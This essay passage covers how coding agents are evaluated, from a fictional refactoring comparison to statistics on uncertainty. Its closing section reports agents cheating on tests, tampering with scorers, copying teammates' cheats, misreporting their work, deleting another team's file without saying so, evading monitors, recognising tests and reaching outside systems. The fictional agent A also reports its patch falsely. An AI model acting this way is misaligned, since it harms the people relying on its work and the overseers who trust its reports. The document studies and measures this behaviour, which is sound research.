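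*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* applied the same kind of comparison to agents that submit their own pull requests. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Large gains in speed appeared only in projects with no earlier sign of AI tools. The similar results make it less likely that the rise in complexity is specific to Cursor. The follow-up was published in January 2026, so neither study covers the current models.

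### What public records leave out

Repository studies cover far more real work than a panel of reviewers could, and can follow it for months. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 pull requests by five agents and by people working in the same repositories, and tracked the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people, which is another reason to distrust claims about "AI agents" in general.

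The study also compared how often projects reverted merged patches. If a project rarely reverts an agent's patches, the agent may have written good ones, or developers may have given it easy tasks and kept the risky ones for themselves, but the repository doesn't record which tasks they kept.

Public repositories also don't record discarded attempts. Projects merged 86.9% of the agents' pull requests in the refactoring study, a far better result than METR's, but the two aren't directly comparable. A developer can run an agent five times and submit only the best attempt, while METR's maintainers saw whatever the agent produced on its only try. Some maintainers may also have merged work that they had asked an agent to do, and according to research cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, many AI pull requests receive no review. A merge can therefore be much weaker evidence of quality than approval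 by one of METR's maintainers.

The records also don't show clearly who wrote the code. A developer may rewrite half of an agent's patch before committing it, which is why Horikawa and colleagues describe their subject as collaborative refactoring by people and AI. Other AI-written patches carry no label. Vanderose found that submitters had disclosed using AI in only 14% of the pull requests that maintainers had flagged as AI slop. A study that relies on disclosure would miss most of these patches and could make agents look better than they are, though it would also miss good patches whose submitters never mentioned the agent.

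## A worked design for an evaluation of refactoring quality

Suppose a software company uses agent B for refactoring and is considering a switch to agent A. Public benchmarks can help it choose, but they use other people's code and instructions, and often test an older version of the agent. The company could run its own evaluation to decide. The design below is based on real studies, though the company and its results are fictional.

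### The decision

In a pilot of 20 tasks, A costs $2.40 a task and B costs $1.50. A developer spends about 20 minutes repairing each unacceptable patch, which costs the company $30. A is therefore worth the extra 90 cents if it produces at least three more acceptable patches than B in every 100 tasks (0.90 ÷ 30 = 3%).

Before the main runs, the team writes down this threshold and its definition of an acceptable patch, which must preserve behaviour, meet every requirement on the task's list, and leave no old code behind. If the team waited for the results, it could choose whichever definition favoured the agent its developers already liked.

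The company will use each model in one particular harness, so it is comparing two complete products. A researcher who wanted to rank models in general would need several harnesses. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows that adding tasks cannot remove the uncertainty that arises when models rank differently in different harnesses.

### Choosing the tasks

The team draws 200 tasks from refactorings that its developers merged in the past two years, in proportion to the work they usually do:

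| Type of refactoring | 1–2 files | 3–10 files | Over 10 files | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting duplicated code | 30 | 25 | 5 | 60 |
| Breaking up large functions or classes | 35 | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| Changing an interface and its callers | 10 | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| Moving or renaming code | 10 | 10 | 15 | 35 |

The four types come from SWE Atlas. Patch size alone doesn't reliably predict difficulty. Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents generally did worse as the expected patch got larger, but did slightly better again above 571 lines, because many of the largest tasks were mass renames.

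Each task gets either a detailed instruction or a brief one, chosen at random, and both agents receive the same text. A brief instruction is fair only if the agent can work out the rest from the code. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built from companies' private code, in which anything the grader checks must be stated or "reasonably discoverable". The team leaves out completely open requests, such as "improve the billing code", because it has no agreed list of requirements to grade them against.

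A model is less likely to have seen the answers in training if the code is private. The team should still check that its contracts prohibit the providers from training on code it sends them. The team also deletes the project history from each task and blocks all network access except to the model, because an agent could otherwise look up the merged patch.

### Fixing the agents and the machines

The team records the exact model and harness versions and uses the effort setting its developers would choose. It also records tokens, time and cost for each run, because "high" effort may not mean the same thing for both agents. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, notes that these settings don't equalise computation across providers.

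A time limit can make a difference in speed look like a difference in ability. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses on Terminal-Bench. At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. Terminus-2 had mostly been running out of time: with limits 32 times as long, most or all of the gap disappeared, and for GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 30 points to five.

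The longer limit may still be wrong, because an answer that takes three hours is a failure for developers who would give up on an agent after one. The team can allow several hours, record when each run finishes, and then count how many tasks each agent completed within an hour.

Memory and processing power affect scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a six-point difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the setups with the most and the least resources. ZenML's summary of the same experiments, *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), reports that raising resources to three times a task's specification mainly prevented spurious crashes, while larger increases helped agents solve more tasks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to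 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks.

The team gives every run three times the memory that the merged patch needs for its build and tests. It also alternates A and B on the same machines, so that a temporary slowdown at the data centre affects both.

The company also has to decide in advance which failed runs to discard. *Accelerate Bench* excludes runs interrupted by a provider's outage but keeps runs in which the agent itself used up all the memory. Epoch AI describes a similar rule for the coding benchmark DeepSWE, which counts timeouts as failures. The company follows these rules, repeats the discarded runs, and reports how many there were for each agent.

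### Three baselines

The first baseline is a patch that changes nothing. It should pass every behaviour test and fail the list of requirements. If it passes both, the task is broken.

For the human baseline, the team picks 50 of the 200 tasks at random and has developers do them without AI. It doesn't use the merged patches as the baseline because developers may have written many of them with an agent. The merged patches are still useful for checking all 200 tasks, since each patch should pass its task's checks.

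The remaining baseline is the set of automatic refactoring commands built into many code editors, which can rename a function everywhere or extract a block of code into a new function. A developer applies these commands wherever they fit the task. If they handle most renames perfectly in a few seconds, an agent's success on renames isn't worth much to the company. The team reports this comparison only for tasks the commands were designed to do, which excludes redesigning an interface.

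Careful checks before the runs won't catch every fault. Terminal-Bench 2.0 had extensive human and automated review before its release, but Buchanan and colleagues found problems in 28 of its 89 tasks. One task required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, which the instructions never mentioned. Fixing the tasks changed some agents' scores by up to 12 points, though the ranking stayed much the same. The company should therefore inspect tasks that both agents fail, as well as a random sample of those they pass, to catch tests that are too lenient.

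### Scoring one patch

One of the 200 tasks has this instruction: "The discount rule is duplicated across the billing code. Put it in one place." The rule appears in four functions. Three of them contain `total * 0.9`, and the fourth, `refund_total`, which works out how much a customer paid, contains `0.9 * total`.

Agent A searches for `total * 0.9`, writes a shared function and changes three functions to use it. It misses `refund_total`, leaves an unused import, and renames some variables in the delivery code. In its final message, it claims that all uses of the discount now go through the shared function, the existing tests pass, and prices are unchanged.

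| Score | Agent A | No change | Developer | Editor's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour preserved | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Functions using the shared rule | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Leftovers | 1 copy, 1 import | 4 copies | None | 1 copy |
| Unrelated lines changed | 18 of 60 | 0 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 35 |
| Blind reviewers who accept | 1 of 2 | – | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Later change succeeds | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
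| False claims in the report | 1 of 3 | – | – | – |
| Cost | $2.40 | $0 | $67.50 | $15 |

By the team's definition, A's patch is not acceptable.

#### Behaviour, completeness and leftovers

The team first checks that the refactoring preserves behaviour, and rejects it if it doesn't. It runs the existing tests, then differential fuzzing on 5,000 orders, including some of exactly 100. It also needs to confirm that these checks exercise the refactored code. Thillen and colleagues accepted a repository for CodeTaste if at least ten tests ran and at least 30% of them passed both before and after the human refactoring. That may be reasonable for collecting tasks from 87 repositories, but a company can set a higher standard for its own code. It could plant a wrong discount in each function and confirm that at least one check fails.

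A developer who knows the billing code writes the list of requirements before either agent runs. Scripts check whatever they can, and a model judge checks the rest. The list needs careful wording because an agent may put the shared function somewhere sensible that the developer didn't think of. SWE Atlas instructs the judge to treat a location introduced by "such as" as only an example, so code in a different shared package can still pass.

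The search for leftover copies also has to find ones that are written differently. A rule that looked only for `total * 0.9` would miss the same copies the agent missed.

#### Unrelated changes

Unrequested edits take time to review and can introduce faults. Lamberti (2026), in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost*, measured "collateral damage" by checking whether an edit changed the results of any block of code the reviewer hadn't asked to change. To validate this method, Lamberti planted damage in all 942 such blocks. The method found every case and raised no false alarms on correct edits.

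But this method would not flag A's renamed variables, because they don't change any results. The company therefore also counts changed lines that the task didn't need, after running the same automatic formatter on every patch. A person has to judge whether some of the changes were needed, since updating a comment three files away may be part of the job. The company uses the count to warn reviewers, not to decide whether a patch is acceptable.

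#### Review and a later change

Two developers independently review each patch from the 50 tasks with a human baseline, without knowing who or what wrote it. They don't see the agent's final message, because it would reveal that an agent wrote the patch. In the example, one reviewer notices the old rule in `refund_total` and the other doesn't. Each task has three patches, from A, B and a developer, so there are 300 reviews, which take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

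The team writes a later change for each of the same 50 tasks and gives it to a third agent, C, whose version and settings stay fixed. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026) uses a similar method, scoring a software library by how well a fixed set of agents can build on it.

In the example, C must raise the discount threshold from 100 to 150. Working from A's patch, it usually edits the shared function and stops, so a customer who pays 120 for an order gets a refund of only 108. The unchanged code has no shared function, so C searches for every discount calculation and usually finds all four, which means a half-finished refactoring can be worse than none. The difference between one success on A's patch and two on the editor's is just chance, because both leave the same copy behind. Four attempts on one task provide very little evidence, so the team should look only at the average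 over all 50 tasks.

#### The final report

The team splits each final message into claims it can check against the patch and the log. A's claim about "all uses" is false, and the other two are true. The team separately records an omission because the message doesn't mention the edits to the delivery code.

Checking is easier if the agent has to list its changes in a fixed format. For their test-writing tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues required agents to list every test they added, and a judge compared the list with the tests. Most models did well. But a required format may make an agent more careful than usual, so the company should require one only if its developers will also require it in everyday work.

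### One combined score or several

A single score would make the decision simple. It would also stop supporters of either agent from picking whichever of the eight results suits them, provided the team fixed the formula in advance.

Combining the results into one score requires weights, which are hard to choose. Suppose the team averages four of A's results: 75% of functions switched over, 70% of changed lines related to the task, 25% success on the later change, and 67% of claims true. The patch scores 59% with equal weights and 48% if the later change counts for half. Readers couldn't tell from either score that refunds could go wrong.

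The scores also overlap. One forgotten copy lowered A's completeness, added a leftover, lost it a reviewer's support, caused most of the later changes to fail, and made a claim in its report false. An average would penalise the same mistake several times, and would also let neatness elsewhere in a patch offset a serious fault.

It is better to base the decision on the share of acceptable patches and report everything else separately. The team can also set a limit for the most worrying results, for example by refusing to switch if A makes clearly more false claims than B. A company without time for all eight scores can start with one or two. Anthropic began its evaluations of Claude Code with narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and later added more complex behaviours such as over-engineering.

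### How certain the result is

#### Runs and tasks

The SWE Atlas refactoring leaderboard gives Claude Fable 5's score of 54.8% a margin of about ±6.8 points. If all 210 runs (three attempts at each of 70 tasks) were independent, the usual formula would give:

> 1.96 × √(0.548 × 0.452 ÷ 210) = ±6.7 points

This nearly matches the published margin. The paper also says that the intervals for its overall scores were computed "at the trial level". So the leaderboard very probably treats the 210 runs as independent, although this is an inference.

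Three attempts at the same task aren't independent, because an agent that fails a hard task once will probably fail it again. If the three attempts always had the same outcome, there would really be only 70 results, and the margin would be ±11.7 points. The truth lies somewhere in between, and depends on ρ, the intraclass correlation. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines this as the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With *m* runs per task, the variance grows by a factor of:

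> 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The margin grows by the square root of this factor.

SWE Atlas's other results give a rough estimate of ρ. Across the whole suite, GPT-5.4 passed 43.5% of its runs. If every run were independent, it would have passed all three attempts on about 8% of tasks, but it did so on 29.2%. Under a standard model of how difficulty varies between tasks, this implies a ρ of about 0.6. The factor is then 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2, and the margin for Fable 5 becomes ±10.0 points. ρ for refactoring alone could be higher or lower.

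Which margin to use also depends on the question. The narrower one is fine for predicting how an agent would do if it tried the same 70 tasks again, but a company deciding how to handle next year's refactorings needs the wider one. Future Ethics's summary of guidance from the US standards institute NIST reports that evaluations often fail to distinguish performance on a particular set of questions from performance in general.

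#### Ten tasks and 640 runs

Real-SWE shows that repeating runs can add little when there are few tasks. Specific Labs ran eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, eight times each, or 640 runs in total. The tasks are unusually realistic. In one, the agent has to fix a billing system in which different businesses settle their taxes differently. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%.

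Each combination had 80 runs, so the gap between the top two is only four runs. If ρ is again 0.6, the factor is 1 + 7 × 0.6 = 5.2. The 80 runs then provide about as much information about new tasks as 15 independent runs would, so the margin of error for Fable 5.1 is roughly ±24 points. Even unlimited repeats of the same ten tasks would provide no more information than about 17 independent runs, while attempting 80 different tasks once each would provide 80 independent runs.

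The comparison between models is more precise than ±24 points suggests, because they all tried the same tasks. But ten tasks are still too few to show which agent would do better on another company's code.

Tasks can also resemble one another, for instance if they come from the same repository. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. If the company later wants to apply its results to projects outside the evaluation, it should group tasks by repository and make the same kind of correction.

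#### Comparing the agents on each task

Both agents attempt all 200 tasks once:

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **A acceptable** | 90 | 30 |
| **A not acceptable** | 16 | 64 |

A succeeds on 60% of tasks and B on 53%. If the team treated these as two separate samples, the difference would be 7 points, ±9.7. But most tasks gave the same result for both agents, so only the other 46 affect the comparison:

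> difference = (30 − 16) ÷ 200 = 7 points

> margin = 1.96 × √(30 + 16 − (30 − 16)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = ±6.6 points

Miller recommends this paired method because it gives a smaller margin of error without requiring more data. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for this kind of analysis.

The interval runs from 0.4 to 13.6 points, so it only just excludes zero. An exact test is slightly less favourable to A. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 16 would occur about 5.4% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. The team should conclude that A is probably better, but that this has not been proved.

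The interval also includes the company's three-point threshold. A saves an estimated $1.20 a task in agent fees and repairs combined, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 77 cents to a saving of $3.17.

#### When repeats help

Before running more tests, the team could check how often two runs of A give different results on the same task. If ρ is 0.6, they would differ on about 38 of the 200 tasks, nearly as many as the 46 on which A and B differed. Most of those 46 differences may therefore be due to luck, and the evidence for A is that they split so unevenly in its favor. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model in this way to check that its method doesn't find differences where none exist.

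Under the same assumption, running every task three times would reduce the margin from ±6.6 to about ±4.3 points. The extra runs would cost about $1,560. Using 600 different tasks would reduce the margin slightly more, to ±3.8, but preparing the 400 additional tasks at an hour each would cost $36,000 in developers' time. So the company should start with enough tasks to represent its work, then add repeats.

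Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is not a substitute for repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found that scores still varied between runs at a temperature of zero. In one case, setting the temperature to zero also cut the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so the team would be testing a different agent from the one its developers use.

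The evaluation could easily cost more than the decision is worth. Preparing the 200 tasks costs $18,000 in developers' time, and the blind reviews add $4,500. If the company does 10,000 refactorings a year, A would save it an estimated $12,000. The full design makes sense only if the company can reuse the tasks for later decisions. Otherwise, the company should run a smaller evaluation.

### What to publish and when to retire a task

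The company can't publish its code, but it can publish:

- how it chose the tasks, with the number of each type and size
- the versions, settings, prompts and limits for both agents
- the scoring rules and the judge's exact version
- results for each task and run under anonymous labels, including discarded runs
- the number of tasks that only A, only B, both or neither completed, since readers can't calculate the paired margin from two percentages

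In the internal records, every score should link to the patch, log and settings behind it. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes 28 prompts on which two systems both failed. The records weren't enough to tell whether the tasks were hard, the setup was missing something, or the systems shared a weakness.

Tasks need maintenance even if nobody edits them, because outside packages and services change. Buchanan and colleagues found 28 faulty tasks, 12 of which had this problem. The company can rerun the merged patches before each evaluation and investigate any that no longer pass.

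Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions by what each change requires. A new first number means that everyone must rerun their agents, for example because the instructions or time limits have changed. A new second number means that old runs need regrading, and a new third number means that existing scores remain valid. If the company finds that a check wrongly requires one particular name for the shared discount function, it can correct the check and regrade the stored patches, but if it rewrites the instruction, it has to rerun both agents.

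Terminal-Bench also retires a task once all the latest models solve it five times out of five, because it no longer helps to distinguish them. A company testing two agents would have only ten clean runs at that point, which are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%. It should wait for more runs before retiring a task, and keep a few easy ones to catch updates that make an agent worse. It should also retire a task if the answer has become public or the task's code no longer resembles what the company's developers work on. Removing easy tasks lowers every agent's score, so the company should compare agents only on the same version of the evaluation.

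## What measured coding failures can add to the debate on AI risk

Researchers can count how often coding agents cheat in ordinary tasks, and people who warn about much larger dangers cite these counts. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) treats simple exploits, deliberate cheating on tests and the July attack on Hugging Face as stages of one progression. Cawley (2026) makes the same inference in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Nobody argues that AI could escape human control because of a refactoring mistake, such as leaving an old discount rule in `print_quote`.

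### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The newest counts come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in early December 2026. One of its benchmarks scores agents by the share of runs in which they cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal, or crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a store of build files shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

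| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The number of runs behind each rate has to be inferred. The 25 scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. One variant per scenario would make 125 runs, but 4.1% of 125 is not a whole number, so some scenarios probably have several variants. The published interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. With that much data, the drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is probably real. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, since it is roughly one cheating run versus six.

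Two very different agents can also have the same average across scenarios. An agent that cheats every time in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4%, and so does an agent that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. A developer could probably find and fix the first agent's fault, while the second's would be much harder to predict. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so readers can get some idea of which kind an agent is.

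The company lists this benchmark under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. But deleting another team's file is careless or presumptuous whether or not it has anything to do with losing control of AI, so using this label assumes what people want to conclude from the score.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

A failure rate measured in agents working alone may not hold for the same agents in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to get around this test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault. Cheating was easy to grade because only an agent that cheated could pass the faulty test.

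When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Multiplying the cheating rates of single agents can't reliably show how often several agents will all cheat. If four agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all four would cheat in about one case in 42,000. If the first agent's cheat is recorded as accepted and each of the others then has a 94% chance of cheating, all four cheat in about one case in 17. A company that relies on several copies of an agent to catch one another's cheating needs to know which calculation applies.

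The record may have acted as permission, or it may just have shown agents a method that worked. Vaid found support for both explanations. When the record included a line about an audit reversing the acceptance, copying of the same cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

Agents also cheated without a teammate's example. When told in one sentence that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 single agents (44%) cheated. With an empty record and no such sentence, 4 of 68 agents using the same model (6%) cheated. Many real projects might reasonably include a sentence like this in their instructions.

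Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the final share of cheaters to 12%. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

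Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By the 3/*n* rule, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

The experimenters planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that no honest solution could pass. In a project with sound tests, agents would have to choose between cheating and failing a test much less often. Nobody yet knows how often real teams of agents accept a first cheat.

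### From a cheating rate to a claim about danger

If Opus 5.5 cheats in 4% of test runs, concluding that systems like it are dangerous still requires several further claims, each with its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent really cheated in about 4% of runs | Clear rules, enough runs, and people checking a sample of the verdicts |
| It also cheats in ordinary work | Logs of real use, graded by a similar definition |
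| It would cheat when much more was at stake | Tests on high-stakes tasks, and experiments on whether the habit carries over |
| It could do serious damage | Tests of its abilities, and an account of its access and the safeguards around it |
| The harm would be large enough to call the system dangerous | The number of runs, the share that do harm, the size of the harm, and a comparison with doing the work another way |

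#### Whether it was cheating

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra has to play chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability to play chess", but a chess engine was available on the machine. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs and never mentioned it in its final message. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that limited it to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain the change.

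Much of what looked like cheating in the first version may have been a reasonable reading of a vague rule. The silence about the engine is harder to excuse, since a player who thought engines were allowed would have had no reason to leave it out. (It might also have seen no reason to mention it.)

Clearer instructions don't always reduce cheating. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR test in which a model cheated in 80% of runs. The rate stayed at 80% when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer had probably intended. So an evaluator has to try several wordings before deciding whether a model misunderstood a rule or ignored it. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, which tested older models, also found that small changes to the prompt could make a large difference.

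Graders can be reliable when the rule is clear. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) checked three ways of detecting cheating against human review and found a model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, though people argue about the ambiguous ones.

#### Whether it happens in ordinary work

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions from SWE-chat and from the team's own use of coding agents. The team used a model judge to look for "overselling", which meant giving the user a falsely favourable picture of the work, and "monitor evasion", which meant weakening review or oversight without permission. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions had severe overselling and 1.9% had severe monitor evasion.

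A session counted as severe if its consequences were serious or if the misconduct was flagrant, so not every severe session was harmful. In one severe case, an agent put questions to its user through a broken tool, which returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices, recorded them as decisions in a file and committed it. The user noticed and the file was reverted, so little damage resulted.

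The measured rate depends heavily on how serious a misstatement must be to count. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports they labelled from the same collection, about 20 times the share of sessions with severe overselling. Neither figure is directly comparable with Gray Swan's 4.1%, because all three use different definitions, but together they show that agents misreport their work and get around checks even outside artificial tests.

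Most failures in refactoring benchmarks don't belong in this argument, because a leftover copy or a silent miss need not involve breaking any rule. They support a more ordinary worry, that people will come to depend on code nobody has checked properly.

#### Whether it carries over to higher stakes

Training experiments give some support to this step. Rogero summarises Anthropic's finding that models which learned to cheat during training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training removed the behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* used a dataset of 8,993 tasks to test whether models trained on cheating that did little harm would then cheat on high-stakes tasks they had not seen, and its title indicates that they did.

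These results show that training a model to cheat can make it worse in other ways, but not that a released model with a 4% cheating rate has changed in this way. It would be useful to test whether the models in Gray Swan's 20-model tracker that cheat most on ordinary tasks also behave worst in high-stakes ones.

The effect of seeing a cheat accepted seems to carry over less than the effect of training. In one of Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32%. But a low cheating rate on easy tasks may not mean a low rate on harder ones. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, and according to Rogero, some that did not cheat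 on standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured cheating on tasks closer to the dangers people worry about, in which agents must break into simulated computer systems while staying within set limits. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates for five models, each tested in 475 runs, from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The margins of error are about two to three percentage points if the runs were independent. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* also describes a task that a setup mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and at one point ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt did no damage, but it involved a real system outside the simulation.

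#### Whether it could do serious damage

An agent that tends to take shortcuts can do little harm without the ability and access to take a harmful one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) treats these factors separately, as means, motive and opportunity. METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

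Cheating rates are only part of the evidence, and they bear mainly on motive. METR expected agents' means to improve substantially within months, so its conclusion about agents in March may already be too reassuring. The companies could also leave the exercise without announcing it, and METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor very relevant.

The last step is to estimate what share of cheats do serious damage, which nobody knows. Suppose developers start a million runs a day and agents cheat in 4% of them, or 40,000. If one cheat in 10,000 did serious damage, there would be four such cases a day. If it were one in ten million, there would be one about every eight months. These two guesses differ by a factor of 1,000, while the best and worst models in Gray Swan's table differ by a factor of about 80. Any conclusion about danger or safety drawn directly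 from the cheating rate therefore depends mostly on a guess about this share.

*Your AIs don't do what you want* collects over 3,000 examples of cheating, the worst of which cost thousands of dollars. It argues that the losses are small only because people still give agents small jobs. That may well be right, but it means that small losses can't be evidence against the argument, so its supporters should say what evidence would count against it. For example, they could track whether the loss per incident rises as agents get more access.

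### The case for measuring first

Ten years ago, cheating was mostly a thought experiment with a few examples from games and simulations. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its vision. They listed this kind of behavior, called reward hacking, as one of five practical research problems. They also argued that people could discuss accidents without extreme scenarios, which could make the discussion speculative and imprecise.

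Their approach has worked rather well for this problem. Vaid can now identify which sentence in the instructions makes an agent cheat, and Gray Swan can report that one Claude Opus model cheats less than its predecessor. That drop challenges the view that cheating is inherent in the technology, though Gemini 3.8 Flash's results give reason to doubt that the problem is nearly solved.

Measurement can also cast doubt on general claims that sound obvious, such as that more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend among the models it tested, and Rogero's survey lists studies pointing both ways. AISI adds that a more capable model could do more harm even if it cheats at the same rate. Still, the lack of a clear trend suggests that companies' training choices affect the rate, and that companies can lower it.

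Shared records also help people find and fix faults in the tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating. NIST, which houses CAISI, cites the example of SWE-bench, whose published logs let outsiders work out how much a loophole had affected past scores. A general argument about whether agents are trustworthy leaves no comparable record to check.

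Counting specific failures can also keep people from arguing over words. Two people can agree that an agent deleted another team's file even if they disagree about whether it has intentions. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, argues that calling agents "rogue" treats software as a person and hides the real issues. AISI avoids part of this problem by using "cheating" to mean actions outside a task's rules, without implying an intention to deceive.

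Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) gives measurement an even larger role. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that organisations would let a system make consequential decisions before it had proved reliable in less critical ones. If so, organisations would treat a high cheating rate as a reason to withhold access, and most of the danger would be avoided without further intervention.

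The attack on Hugging Face counts against this view. The agents responsible were taking a test, and nobody had judged them reliable enough to access another company's systems. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had also exploited an internal system for over two months before a crash revealed it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better isolation and logging are ordinary remedies for ordinary security failures. That is a good reply if companies adopt the remedies quickly enough, but agents clearly sometimes gain access before they have been shown to be reliable.

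### What measurement can't settle

A rare disaster may never appear in a test. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a million runs, an evaluator would need about three million runs without one. A system that doesn't exist yet can't be tested. Even an agent that never cheats could put people out of work or concentrate power in a few companies, and its logs wouldn't show either effect because neither happens within a single run.

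Agents can also notice that they are being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts led by Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing less reliable. Rogero describes 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answers to a benchmark, in some cases after working out which benchmark it was taking, and succeeded in two. If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, then a low cheating rate is partly due to that recognition. Studies of real sessions avoid most of this problem, but they can only be done once people are using the agent.

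The choice of what to measure can also distort the debate. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that a high standard of proof skews attention towards harms that are easy to measure and have happened before. For example, researchers know a lot about cheating on programming tasks partly because a computer can grade thousands of them overnight, and nobody has a comparable grader for AI's effect on public trust.

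Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies control much of the evidence, and that tobacco companies used calls for more research to delay regulation. They want governments to adopt rules that produce more evidence, such as requirements to document systems and report incidents. Such rules might help, since any of the four companies in METR's risk assessment could have pulled out.

Governments sometimes have to choose before good data exist. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action may turn out to be useless or harmful, but waiting for proof may leave society exposed. Measuring how often coding agents cheat does not resolve this dilemma. A legislator still has to weigh the harm of acting needlessly against the harm of acting too late, and both are harder to value in money than a developer's time.

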